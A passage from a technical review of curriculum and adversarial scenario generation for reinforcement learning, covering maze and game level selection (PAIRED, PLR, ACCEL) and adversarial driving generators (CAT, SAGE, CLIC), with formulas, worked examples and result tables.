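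In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also improved performance on the training levels. This is surprising because a larger set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the improvement to an implicit curriculum. A large random set contains both easy and hard levels, and what the policy learns on the easy ones helps it with the hard ones, even though nobody has sorted them by difficulty.

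They also trained policies on a fixed sequence of levels. A policy moved on only after completing a level, and any failure sent it back to the start. Most policies became competent at the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. The sequence was not sorted by difficulty, so the experiment did not test an easy-to-hard order, but a policy can evidently progress through a series of stages by memorising them. A driving curriculum that runs through a small set of scripted cut-ins could give the same false impression of progress.

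### A teacher that maximises regret

The rule in Justesen and colleagues' experiment needs a difficulty setting. Unsupervised environment design does without one. The designer specifies only what may vary, such as the positions of walls, and a teacher algorithm keeps choosing levels to suit the current policy. Dennis and colleagues introduced the idea together with PAIRED, their regret-based method for designing mazes. One round of training has four steps:

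1. The teacher, itself a neural network, builds a maze on an empty grid by placing the starting point, then the goal, then one block at a time.
2. The policy and a second agent each attempt the maze several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the second agent's best return minus the policy's average return.
4. The teacher and the second agent update to increase this number, and the policy updates to reduce it.

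If quick solutions earn a higher reward, the second agent gets its highest reward in simple mazes. The teacher's reward is then highest for the easiest maze that the second agent can solve but the policy cannot.

Dennis and colleagues tested the policies on mazes designed by people, with 50 attempts per maze across five training runs. Policies trained with PAIRED solved a maze called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a harder one called Maze in 18%. Policies trained by a teacher whose goal was to minimise their return solved the two mazes in 10% and 0% of attempts, and policies trained with uniform sampling, which places the blocks at random, solved neither.

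A second experiment used a rising schedule much like those in driving research. An adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot, and a cap on those forces rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength over 300 iterations. The schedule protected training until the cap reached full strength. An adversary rewarded for low returns could then make the task impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. Under the same schedule, the regret-based adversary kept the task solvable, and the robot that trained against it also coped better with unfamiliar masses and friction.

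The maze result has held up less well. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, point out that the original experiment let the PAIRED teacher place up to 50 blocks but limited uniform sampling to 25. When they gave both methods 50 blocks, uniform sampling did better than PAIRED, and after about 500 million steps the policy it trained solved almost all the test mazes. Random mazes with enough blocks were complex enough to teach the policy what it needed, so at least part of PAIRED's apparent advantage came from its higher block limit.

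### Storing and replaying levels

Training a teacher network is difficult, and a simpler approach is to keep a record of levels and return to the useful ones. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, proposed a method of this kind, usually known as PLR. At the start of each episode it either draws a new level or replays an old one. After the episode it gives the level a score based on how badly the policy's value function, which predicts the return still to come, misjudged what happened. The error at step t is

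δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where r_t is the reward, γ the discount factor and V(s) the predicted return from state s. The score combines these errors over the episode:

S = (1/T) × Σ_t | Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} × δ_k |

Here T is the length of the episode, and λ sets how much later errors count. If a policy always fails a level, the value function learns to expect failure and the score is low, and the same goes for constant success. Levels with mixed results are harder to predict and should score higher. The chance of replaying level i is then

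P(i) = (1 − ρ) × P_score(i) + ρ × P_stale(i)

P_score is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where the level with the highest score has rank 1. P_stale is proportional to the number of episodes since the level last came up. On the Procgen games, ρ and β were both 0.1, so the top level gets 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) times the score weight of the second, and roughly 90% of the replay probability until its score drops. The staleness term refreshes the other levels' scores, which describe an older version of the policy. The method improved on uniform sampling only when it used both terms.

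With 200 training levels per game, Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) raised average return on unseen levels by 28% over uniform sampling, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. The gain ranged from a near tripling in BigFish (3.7 to 10.9) to none in Maze (5.5 with both methods). Both methods drew on the same 200 levels, so the gain must come from how often each level was played and in what order. An existing method that alters the images shown to the policy, and samples levels uniformly, gained 30%, and combining it with PLR gained 76%.

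Jiang and colleagues also ran PLR on mazes of known difficulty, without giving it the difficulty labels. The replayed levels still became harder over time. In the hardest set, this shift began only after about 4,000 updates, yet PLR with 6,000 training levels eventually outperformed uniform sampling from all four billion possible levels. Each method had only three runs, but the result suggests that good selection can make up for having far fewer levels.

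The 2021 paper on replay introduced a robust version of PLR in which the policy still plays new random levels so that the algorithm can score them, but updates only on replayed ones. The reason is a theoretical result that assumes training settles into an equilibrium, where neither the policy nor the level selection can improve by changing alone. At such an equilibrium, if a fraction f of training uses random levels and returns lie between 0 and 1, the policy's worst-case regret is within 2f of the lowest achievable. That margin is zero if no training uses random levels, but 1 if half does, which guarantees nothing. No theorem shows that training reaches such an equilibrium, or that scores based on prediction errors measure regret accurately.

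The table gives average returns over ten runs, after 250 million steps with a limit of 25 blocks. The figures are rounded to one decimal place, so 0.0 means the policy rarely or never reached the goal.

| Method | Labyrinth | Maze | Average of eight test mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Teacher minimising return | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIRED | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| PLR | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
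| Robust PLR | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Another of their experiments is closer to driving, though there are no other cars on the track. Policies trained from camera-style images on randomly generated circuits, then drove replicas of 20 Formula One tracks whose shapes the generator could not produce. Robust PLR did best, with significantly higher returns than ordinary PLR despite making half as many updates. PAIRED did worse than uniform sampling here too. Its teacher came to choose simple tracks that happened to favour the second agent, and the policy eventually drove badly even on those.

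### Building hard levels from easy ones

Replay can only return to levels that random generation has already found, and in a large design space, random generation may almost never produce a level of the right difficulty. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds a step to replay that builds such levels gradually. ACCEL starts with very simple levels, such as an empty room. After the policy trains on a replayed level, the algorithm makes a few random edits to it, such as adding or removing a block. The policy plays the edited level without learning from it, and the algorithm stores the level if its estimated regret is high. The method relies on similar levels having similar regret, so that a small change to a useful level often produces another useful one.

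ACCEL comes closest of these methods to what driving researchers mean by raising risk step by step, and it has some of the best results on unseen levels. In mazes far larger than any in training, it reached the goal in 53% of attempts, compared with 25% for robust PLR, while the other methods failed. The successful policies had learned to follow the wall on their left, a rule that solves any maze whose walls are all connected.

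The other main test used a simulated two-legged walker on rough ground. In one version, the training terrain included stumps, pits and uneven surfaces, but no stairs. The table shows how often the walkers completed each kind of terrain after the same number of updates. "Learning progress" refers to ALP-GMM, a method that favours terrain where the policy's performance is changing fastest.

| Test terrain | PLR | Learning progress | ACCEL |
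|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Pits | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| All obstacles at extreme settings | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Stairs, absent from training | 2% | 1% | 12% |

Stairs are the closest thing in these experiments to a new kind of danger. ACCEL was clearly better on them, but it still failed 88% of the time. Most of its advantage was on familiar kinds of obstacles.

Parker-Holder and colleagues also measured the effect of each of the method's two parts. Adding edits to PLR improved performance, and starting from simple levels improved it further, particularly for the walker. The walker loses 100 points when it falls, and they suggest that on terrain that is too hard, it may learn to avoid falling by not trying to walk. This matches the concern about early danger in driving. However, starting simple also changes which levels the policy sees, so the result supports including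 easy levels early but not any particular order afterwards.

### Do the methods find the levels they are looking for?

All of these methods depend on estimating regret, and Rutherford and colleagues checked whether the estimates work. They collected 2,500 levels of simulated robot navigation, spread evenly from those a trained policy always failed to those it always passed, and compared each level's estimated regret with its learnability. One of the two standard regret estimates did not correlate with learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. The other correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the policy had already mastered.

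The levels that PLR and ACCEL stored during training were, on average, little more learnable than levels drawn at random. Average learnability, out of a possible 0.25, was 0.01 to 0.02 for the stored levels and 0.01 for the random ones. The success rate on the median stored level was 95% to 100%.

Their alternative, sampling for learnability, is much simpler. At regular intervals it runs the current policy on several thousand random levels, calculates each level's learnability, p(1 − p), and keeps the highest-scoring levels for training. The selected levels had an average learnability of 0.22.

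Rutherford and colleagues tested each policy on 10,000 new solvable levels and compared the methods on the levels where each policy did worst. They ran those levels a second time before calculating success rates, because a policy can do badly on a level by chance. In single-robot navigation, all the methods, including uniform sampling, had similar success rates averaged over all levels, but sampling for learnability did better in the worst cases. In Minigrid mazes, most methods did about equally well on the usual human-designed tests, and the difference was again in the worst cases. That difference largely disappeared in mazes with half as many walls.

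Choosing levels that suit the current policy still helps, at least on the hardest levels, but the most widely used scores often fail to identify such levels. Selecting solvable levels by failure rate, which approximates true regret, did about as well as sampling for learnability, so the weakness lies in the estimates of regret rather than in regret itself. However, the 10,000 test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so these worst cases are rare arrangements of familiar obstacles.

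None of the game experiments compares the same levels in sorted and shuffled order. Wu and colleagues compared sorted and shuffled order in image recognition, and found that easy-first order helped only when training was short or the labels contained errors. Hardest-first order did not help even then. The maze results are compatible with the finding about short training. Replay was ahead at 250 million steps with sparse mazes, but uniform sampling caught up by 500 million steps with denser ones. This comparison is only suggestive, because both the training length and the mazes changed.

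The most recent evidence, from the driving experiments of Koprulu and colleagues, also suggests a gain in speed. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still use the replay rule, combining scores with staleness in the same way. The 2026 paper still gives the typical choice as the two regret estimates that Rutherford and colleagues criticised.

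### How driving differs

A maze does not change while the policy learns, but other drivers react to the policy, and in simulators where one policy controls every car, each update also changes the traffic. A scenario's stored score then goes out of date even if the scenario file stays the same. The closest equivalent in these experiments is the robot navigation task in which four robots share a map. In that task, PLR and ACCEL did not beat uniform sampling, while sampling for learnability beat all three.

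Uniform sampling is also a stronger baseline in mazes than in driving, because scattering blocks at random produces mazes of every difficulty, while randomly drawn recordings of traffic contain almost no danger. Training on generated dangerous scenarios could therefore improve driving more than any curriculum improved performance in mazes, even if the order of the scenarios makes no difference.

Generalising to a new maze is in one respect easier than generalising to a new danger on the road. A new maze rearranges the same walls, and following one wall solves a large class of mazes, but no rule that simple covers both a car cutting in and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. More than 99% of Procgen levels are also thought to be solvable, whereas a generator that searches for crashes will readily produce ones that nobody could avoid.

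The consequences of failure also differ. A policy that gets lost in a maze loses only that episode, so a rise in average success from 40% to 60% is a good result. A driving policy that succeeds in 99% of dangerous scenarios still crashes or gets stuck in one out of a hundred, and the difference between 99% and 99.9% is hard to see in an average over all scenarios.

Finally, a game's generator defines the whole world in which the policy will be tested. Jiang and colleagues name driving as a case where this does not hold. A completely faithful simulation would have to include other drivers who behave like real ones, and building those drivers means solving much the same problem the simulation was supposed to help with.

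## Raising the aggression of other cars on a schedule: CAT and SAGE

A control for how aggressively another car behaves is the closest equivalent in driving to a game's difficulty setting. Nie and colleagues built such a control into their scenario generator, SAGE (steerable adversarial scenario generator), and raised the aggression on a fixed schedule while a policy trained. Ding and colleagues had suggested something similar in their survey. SAGE builds on an earlier system, CAT (closed-loop adversarial training), which keeps generating new attacks against the current policy but has no control for their severity.

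### How CAT chooses an attack

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, start from 500 recorded Waymo scenarios, each nine seconds long. In every scenario the dataset labels one other car as interacting with the ego vehicle, and this car becomes the adversary. CAT keeps the first second of the recording and replaces the adversary's remaining eight seconds as follows:

1. DenseTNT, a network trained to predict ordinary traffic, proposes 32 paths that the adversary might take and gives each a probability.
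2. CAT retrieves the ego vehicle's paths from its last five runs through the scenario, each weighted by how likely the policy was to produce it.
3. It compares every adversary path with every ego path. If the two cars first overlap at time step k, the pair gets a collision score of 0.99^k. If they never overlap, it gets zero.
4. It runs the scenario with the adversary path that has the highest total score.

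The total score of adversary path i is

score(i) = P_i × Σ_j Q_j × C_ij

where P_i is the predicted probability of the path, Q_j is the weight of ego run j and C_ij is the collision score of the pair. Zhang and colleagues derive this product from Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the ego vehicle reacts to the adversary but the adversary does not react back. A path scores highly if a real driver might plausibly take it and it would hit the ego vehicle where the policy tends to drive. The factor of 0.99 favours early collisions, because predictions become less reliable further ahead. The preference is mild, though. At ten steps per second, a collision at the very end of the eight seconds still counts 45%.

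This example of one selection uses invented numbers. Suppose there are only three candidate paths and two past runs. The ego vehicle kept its speed in run 1, which has weight 0.6, and slowed down in run 2, which has weight 0.4.

| Adversary's path | Probability | Against run 1 | Against run 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.70 | No collision | No collision | 0 |
| Cuts in, leaving a moderate gap | 0.25 | Step 40: 0.67 | No collision | 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.10 |
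| Swerves sharply at the ego vehicle | 0.05 | Step 15: 0.86 | Step 20: 0.82 | 0.05 × (0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.82) = 0.04 |

CAT runs the cut-in, although the swerve would have hit the ego vehicle in both runs. If the policy learns to slow down for cut-ins, so that its recent runs all avoid this one, the cut-in's score falls to zero and CAT runs the swerve instead. Attacks can therefore become more severe as the policy improves, without any schedule. But an experimenter cannot choose a mild attack, because CAT always runs the highest-scoring path. CAT also alters every training scenario from the start.

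Two later descriptions of CAT leave out the plausibility factor. Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2024), who present a rival generator in *SEAL*, describe a selection based on collisions alone. So do Nie and colleagues, who say they follow the original implementation. If the code does work this way, it would help explain the odd attacks they report, such as cars spinning in place, because the selection step would not account for how plausible a path is.

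### What training with CAT achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained policies from scratch on 400 of the scenarios and tested them on the other 100, first as recorded and then with attacks that CAT aimed at the policy under test. They compared CAT with three alternatives: a replay baseline, a rule-based generator that bends the adversary's path across the ego vehicle's route, and a set of attacks prepared before training, one per scenario, each aimed at the path of the human driver in the recording. The table gives percentages, with the spread between runs.

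| Trained on | Route completed, recorded traffic | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Route completed, CAT attacks | Crash rate, CAT attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 72.9 ± 2.1 | 19.9 ± 2.0 | 63.5 ± 1.5 | 43.3 ± 1.1 |
| Rule-based attacks | 62.4 ± 4.0 | 15.6 ± 2.0 | 56.7 ± 4.7 | 30.3 ± 3.3 |
| Attacks prepared in advance | 68.9 ± 1.1 | 17.2 ± 1.8 | 63.5 ± 1.5 | 37.0 ± 1.7 |
| CAT | 72.5 ± 2.0 | 13.4 ± 0.9 | 67.6 ± 1.9 | 28.2 ± 1.6 |

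(The first and third rows have the same route completion under attack, down to the second decimal place and the spread, so one of them may be a copying error.)

Training with CAT lowered the crash rate in both tests, and the policy completed about as much of its routes in recorded traffic as the replay baseline. Training with rule-based attacks also reduced crashes, but it lowered route completion by about ten points. Attacks prepared in advance helped much less than CAT. This supports updating the attacks during training, though CAT's attacks were also more varied and aimed at where the policy actually drove.

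The test attacks came from the same generator as the training attacks, which gave the CAT-trained policy an advantage. Stoler and colleagues repeated the comparison with a harder test. To the generated attacks they added unmodified Waymo scenes that an earlier method had picked out as relevant to safety, and they kept these scenes out of training. They also counted how often the car left the road. The table gives the percentage of episodes with each outcome.

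| Trained on | CAT attacks: success | Crash | Off road | Hard real scenes: success | Crash | Off road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 32 | 46 | 22 | 28 | 38 | 33 |
| CAT | 32 | 32 | 40 | 24 | 38 | 37 |
| SEAL | 42 | 32 | 24 | 38 | 29 | 33 |

Against CAT's attacks, the CAT-trained policy had a crash rate 14 percentage points lower than the replay baseline, similar to the gain Zhang and colleagues found. But it left the road 18 percentage points more often, and its success rate did not improve. Zhang and colleagues' crash rate counts only collisions with other road users, so a policy that avoids a collision by driving off the road looks safer by that measure. In the hard real scenes, training with CAT did not reduce crashes.

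SEAL did better in those scenes. Its adversary reacts to the ego vehicle during the episode, using manoeuvres learned from simulated drivers. SEAL favours attacks that cause a crash or force the ego vehicle to brake hard or swerve. This result suggests that the way an adversary drives in training strongly affects how well a policy handles real danger, whatever the schedule.

### Two generators blended into one

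SAGE starts from the same DenseTNT network as CAT. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of it, which they call experts, one to produce aggressive paths and the other realistic ones. Each path gets an aggression score A. If the adversary collides with the ego vehicle at time t, out of a total time T, then

A = 10 × (1 − t/T)

and if it only comes close, A = exp(−0.2d), where d is the smallest distance between the centres of the two cars in metres. A crash two seconds into the eight-second period scores 7.5, while passing at a distance of five metres scores 0.37. Each path also gets a realism penalty P for extreme acceleration, sharp turning and spinning at low speed. The aggressive expert learns to prefer paths with a high value of 0.9A − 0.1P, and the realistic expert those with a high value of 0.1A − 0.9P.

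Suppose a violent path has A = 7.5 and P = 9, and a gentle one has A = 0.37 and P = 2. For the aggressive expert, the violent path scores far higher, at 5.85 against 0.13. For the realistic expert, the gentle path scores higher, at −1.76 against −7.35.

For each scenario, the network generates 32 candidate paths. The fine-tuning algorithm forms up to eight pairs from them and adjusts the network to make the better path in each pair more probable and the worse one less probable.

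Any feasible path ranks above any infeasible one, regardless of how aggressive or smooth each is. A path is infeasible if the adversary would cross an impassable road edge or hit another background vehicle. When Nie and colleagues removed the feasibility condition, the penalty for crossing lines rose from 1.08 to 11.65. Replacing the condition with an ordinary weighted penalty reduced it to 1.49, so most of the benefit comes from penalising map violations in some form, and the strict condition adds a little more.

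The condition is a strict rule for ranking paths during fine-tuning, but it does not guarantee that every generated path is feasible, and nearly 90% were. The condition also covers only what the adversary can do, so a feasible attack may still leave the ego vehicle no way to escape. A gives the highest scores to the earliest crashes, which are often the hardest to avoid. Mei and colleagues later required their own generator to produce attacks that the ego vehicle could escape.

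To set the severity, SAGE blends the parameters of the two experts:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_real + λθ_adv

The mixed network is the realistic expert at λ = 0 and the aggressive expert at λ = 1. Setting λ to 0.75 gives, without further training, a single network in which each parameter is three quarters of the way from its value in the realistic expert to its value in the aggressive one.

There is no general reason why the average of two neural networks should work. It tends to work here because both experts started from the same network. Write θ_ref for the parameters of that network, and Δ_adv and Δ_real for the changes that fine-tuning made to it. Then

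θ(λ) = θ_ref + λΔ_adv + (1 − λ)Δ_real

so a blend is the original traffic model plus a share of each change. Networks fine-tuned from a common starting point on related tasks can often be joined by a straight line along which performance stays high, a property known as linear mode connectivity. Small steps in λ then produce small changes in behaviour, without a stretch in the middle where the network breaks down.

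Nie and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which both rewards fall off quadratically from their best points, at the same rate. The two experts then lie on the line between the best parameters for pure aggression and those for pure realism, and so does the best generator for any compromise. If a user gives aggression a weight μ, and each expert gave its preferred goal a weight β, the best blend is

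λ = (μ + β − 1) ÷ (2β − 1)

With β = 0.9, as in their experiments, a user who wants μ = 0.7 would set λ to 0.75, and the blend is exactly optimal for any μ between 0.1 and 0.9. For less regular rewards, they prove only an upper bound on the loss, which grows with the squared distance between the two experts. The proof assumes that the rewards are smooth and strongly concave near the solutions, which is a lot to assume for a neural network. In their measurements, the blends' rewards were close to, or sometimes above, the straight line between the two experts' rewards.

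In Nie and colleagues' comparison, blending parameters gave more realistic paths at a given level of aggression than averaging trajectories did. Averaging trajectories would be simpler, but the average of a path that stays in its lane and one that cuts across could straddle the lane marking for several seconds.

### Whether the setting matches the danger

A higher setting helps a curriculum only if it makes the scenarios more dangerous for the policy. Nie and colleagues tested three settings against four kinds of driver, none of which was learning. The table shows the percentage of attacks that ended in a collision.

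| Driver under attack | Setting 0 | Setting 0.5 | Setting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded human path | 16.3 | 50.4 | 76.2 |
| Standard car-following model | 13.9 | 21.0 | 33.5 |
| Policy trained on recorded traffic | 11.2 | 13.7 | 28.4 |
| Rule-based expert that brakes for predicted collisions | 4.9 | 11.1 | 19.8 |

The collision rate rises with the setting in every row, but not evenly. For the trained policy, the most relevant case here, raising the setting from 0 to 0.5 adds 2.5 points, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds 14.7. If an experimenter raised the setting steadily from 0 to 1, the danger would barely change at first and then climb quickly.

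At the top setting, SAGE hit the trained policy about as often as CAT did (28.4% against 30.3%), but its penalty for crossing lines was about a fifth of CAT's, and its realism penalties were much lower. This is partly to be expected, since SAGE was trained to minimise those penalties. On a separate measure, which compared the speeds of generated and recorded cars, CAT was slightly closer to real traffic when both methods attacked the replayed human path.

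*LD-Scene* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents another generator, in which the severity label of an attack does not always match the collision rate. The generator, tested on nuScenes, lets a user describe an attack in ordinary language. A language model classifies the request as weak, medium or strong, using cues such as "gentle" for weak and "aggressive" for strong. The model then writes a loss function whose weights lie between 0 and 1 for a weak attack, 1 and 10 for a medium one, and 10 and 100 for a strong one. This function steers a diffusion model, which turns random noise into traffic step by step, towards the requested collision.

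| LD-Scene level | Adversary hits ego vehicle | Adversary leaves the road | Adversary's forward/backward acceleration | Adversary's sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30.6% | 10.8% | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Medium | 40.8% | 12.5% | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Strong | 39.3% | 14.5% | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Strong attacks involved harder acceleration and more off-road driving than medium ones, but slightly fewer collisions with the ego vehicle. A curriculum that moved from medium to strong would make the adversary drive more violently without making the scenarios more dangerous, as measured by collisions. LD-Scene also took an average of 229 seconds to generate its results, against about three seconds per scene for CAT, which makes it impractical for a training run with thousands of episodes.

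Adjustable severity is also useful in testing. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) describes an adversary with five levels of confrontation. The adversary trains at a randomly chosen level in each episode. Only the test raises the level step by step, starting from the lowest, to judge how much confrontation the driving system can handle.

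### A timetable for intensity and frequency

SAGE's curriculum raises the intensity and frequency of attacks according to the number of training steps completed. Intensity is the setting λ, which rises linearly from 0.5 to 1.0. Frequency is the probability that the next episode contains an attack, and it rises from 0.1 to 0.9. If the episode contains an attack, SAGE generates it against the policy's most recent path in that scenario. Otherwise the policy drives through the scenario as recorded.

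In Nie and colleagues' formula, the frequency reaches 0.9 at the end of training, but they write that it does so halfway through. The table shows both versions, with a straight-line rise to the halfway point assumed for the second.

| Share of training completed | Intensity λ | Frequency by the formula | Frequency by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 0.625 | 30% | 50% |
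| 50% | 0.75 | 50% | 90% |
| 75% | 0.875 | 70% | 90% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 90% | 90% |

Averaged over training, attacks make up 50% of episodes according to the formula and 70% according to the text. If the text is right, the policy gets much less practice in recorded traffic during the second half of training.

In this experiment, making attacks more frequent raises the risk far more than making them more intense. The collision rates of the fixed policy trained on recorded traffic give a rough estimate of the two effects. At the start of the schedule, 10% of episodes contain an attack and 13.7% of attacks succeed, so about 1.4% of episodes contain a successful attack. By the end, 90% of episodes contain an attack and 28.4% of attacks succeed, which raises the share to about 25.6%. This is roughly a nineteenfold increase, with a factor of nine from frequency and a factor of two from intensity.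 The policy in training improves during the schedule, so its actual crash rate would rise less.

The schedule does not depend on how well the policy drives, so a training run that starts badly gets the same increase in danger as one that starts well, and could fall further behind. Nie and colleagues suggest adapting the curriculum to the policy's progress in future work.

### What training with SAGE achieved

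Nie and colleagues used 370 of CAT's 500 scenarios, dropping those in which the adversary's recorded path was too short or already crossed the map's boundaries. They used 300 for training and 70 for testing. They trained some policies on recorded traffic alone and others with one of three generators, and tested every policy in recorded traffic and against attacks from all three generators. This table gives collision rates in per cent, with the spread they report.

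| Trained on | Recorded traffic | SAGE attacks | CAT attacks | Rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 23 ± 2 | 44 ± 6 | 45 ± 5 | 46 ± 5 |
| Rule-based attacks | 13 ± 0 | 33 ± 2 | 35 ± 3 | 29 ± 4 |
| CAT | 18 ± 5 | 37 ± 4 | 30 ± 5 | 39 ± 4 |
| SAGE | 16 ± 5 | 31 ± 2 | 31 ± 4 | 33 ± 4 |

The next table shows how much of their routes the same policies completed, also in per cent.

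| Trained on | Recorded traffic | SAGE attacks | CAT attacks | Rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 72 ± 4 | 62 ± 4 | 67 ± 4 | 64 ± 3 |
| Rule-based attacks | 63 ± 4 | 50 ± 4 | 57 ± 5 | 56 ± 6 |
| CAT | 67 ± 2 | 58 ± 2 | 66 ± 4 | 63 ± 4 |
| SAGE | 77 ± 2 | 69 ± 3 | 68 ± 3 | 66 ± 4 |

Under attack, the SAGE-trained policy had 13 to 15 fewer collisions per hundred episodes than the replay baseline and completed at least as much of its routes. Nie and colleagues do not state how many seeds they used. If the spreads are standard deviations over three seeds, two methods with a spread of four points each must differ by about 6.5 points for the difference to exceed twice its standard error. The gains over the replay baseline under attack are well above twice the standard error, but most differences in collisions between SAGE and CAT are not.

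The results against unfamiliar attacks are the most relevant to new dangers. Against each generator's attacks, the policy trained with that generator had the fewest collisions, as one would expect if policies partly learn the style of their training adversary. Against the other generators' attacks, the CAT-trained policy's collision rate was 7 to 9 points higher than against CAT's, and the policy trained on rule-based attacks had a rate 4 to 6 points higher than against its own. The SAGE-trained policy did about equally well against CAT's attacks and SAGE's, and only about 2 points worse against the rule-based ones. The three sets of attacks were about equally hard for the replay baseline, so this pattern is unlikely to come from one set being easier.

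This is some evidence that training with SAGE transfers better, but the tests are similar to the training. All three generators change the path of one labelled car in the same kind of Waymo scene, and SAGE and CAT start from the same prediction network. Nie and colleagues did not test on hard real scenes like those in which Stoler and colleagues found no benefit from CAT.

SAGE's clearest advantage over CAT is that its policy kept driving normally. In recorded traffic, the SAGE-trained policy was about 3% faster on average than the replay baseline, while the CAT-trained policy was 20% slower and the one trained on rule-based attacks was 34% slower. The rule-based method's low collision rate in recorded traffic is therefore partly due to slow driving. The slower speeds fit the argument that too much danger early in training makes a policy timid, which Nie and colleagues credit their curriculum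 with preventing. However, Zhang and colleagues found that CAT, which has no schedule, caused almost no loss of route completion in recorded traffic, so its slow driving in the later experiment may depend on details of the training.

### The missing comparison

Nie and colleagues ran ablations only on the generator. They drop the map condition, drop the realism penalty or change the fine-tuning method, and measure the resulting attacks. These tests don't include a driving policy trained with SAGE at a constant intensity and frequency. It is also unclear whether the CAT and rule-based runs used the rising frequency. If they attacked in every episode, as CAT originally did, the SAGE-trained policy had far more practice in ordinary traffic. That alone could explain why it drove faster and completed more of its routes, but more realistic attacks could explain it too.

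The results therefore support training on SAGE's mixture of attacks and recorded traffic, but they give no separate evidence for raising the risk gradually. Because severity is an explicit setting, an experimenter could easily run a control that takes the sequence of settings from a SAGE run, including the episodes without an attack, and shuffles it. SAGE would still aim each attack at the current policy, so the control would remove only the gradual rise in risk.

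Attacks are more frequent and more severe late in the schedule, so their average intensity is about 0.8 under either version of the timetable. Drawing the intensity evenly between 0.5 and 1.0 would give a slightly lower average of 0.75.

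## Choosing scenarios by the policy's own failures: CLIC and CurricuVLM

SAGE raises the aggression of other cars at the same pace whether the policy is learning well or badly. CLIC and CurricuVLM instead define difficulty by what the current policy gets wrong. CLIC (closed-loop individualised curricula) chooses from a library of stored scenarios, favouring those in which the policy will probably have an accident. CurricuVLM uses a language model to work out what the policy's recent crashes have in common, then generates new scenarios to match.

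### Predicting collisions from past failures

A network can learn from the policy's results on a sample of stored scenarios to predict which scenarios in the library the policy will fail. Testing the policy on every scenario after each update would identify the failures exactly, but this takes too long when the library is large.

In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) at Waymo used a fixed scale of difficulty. They trained a network on the simulated collisions and near misses of several earlier planning systems to estimate how hard a ten-second recording is for planners in general. They then used the network's scores to choose training data for a new planner, which learned by imitating recorded driving. Prioritising difficult recordings cut collisions by 15% compared with training on all the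 data, although the planner used only a tenth of it. The test recordings were an ordinary sample of driving from a different period. Some situations are evidently hard for many planners, so a shared scale can be useful.

*Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula* (Niu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) makes the prediction specific to the policy in training. Its library holds 65,494 scenarios on a straight three-lane highway, in which one to four cars try to hit the ego vehicle. A generator had designed these attacks against a different driving policy, which had an accident in 81% of them. The attacking cars replay stored paths and do not react, so they often miss an ego vehicle whose policy drives differently. Even an untrained policy got through 62% of the scenarios.

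Each round of CLIC has four steps:

1. The current policy drives through 4,096 scenarios drawn at random, and CLIC records whether it crashes or leaves the road in each.
2. A small network trains on these results to predict the probability of an accident from the starting state and the paths of the other cars.
3. The network scores the whole library, and CLIC draws 128 scenarios for training according to the scores.
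4. The policy trains for ten episodes on each of the 128 scenarios.

If f_j is the predicted accident probability in scenario j, the chance of drawing that scenario is

P(j) = f_j ÷ Σ_i f_i

Suppose the library held only three cut-ins, with predicted accident probabilities of 2%, 50% and 98%. CLIC would draw the mild one 1% of the time, the moderate one 33% and the severe one 65%. Weighting by learnability would instead give the moderate cut-in 86% and the other two 7% each. CLIC therefore concentrates on scenarios that the policy nearly always fails, including any unavoidable crashes. Mei and colleagues later used a similar prediction of the policy's success before running a scenario, but chose only from solvable scenarios.

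The predictions are fairly good. In a separate test with an untrained policy, the network trained on 4,096 results and then correctly predicted the outcomes of about 88% of the remaining scenarios. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right about 62% of the time.

### CLIC against preset curricula

Niu and colleagues compared CLIC with random selection, with training only on scenarios that the policy had just failed in step 1, and with an equal mix of the two. They also compared it with prioritised experience replay, which reuses individual moments of driving rather than whole scenarios. Two other baselines followed a preset curriculum. One began with scenarios that had one attacking car and gradually added scenarios with more. The other went from low to high through five bands of accident probability, predicted for the policy before training.

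In the table, a scenario counts as risky if the untrained policy failed it and simple if the policy passed it. The figures are percentages of scenarios passed after training, with the spread over five seeds.

| Scenario selection | All | Risky | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIC | 79.8 ± 1.7 | 62.3 ± 3.1 | 90.3 ± 1.6 |
| Recent failures only | 77.5 ± 2.5 | 60.3 ± 3.8 | 87.9 ± 2.3 |
| Half random, half recent failures | 76.4 ± 1.1 | 58.4 ± 2.4 | 87.2 ± 1.5 |
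| Preset, by number of cars | 76.2 ± 1.9 | 58.0 ± 3.7 | 87.4 ± 2.6 |
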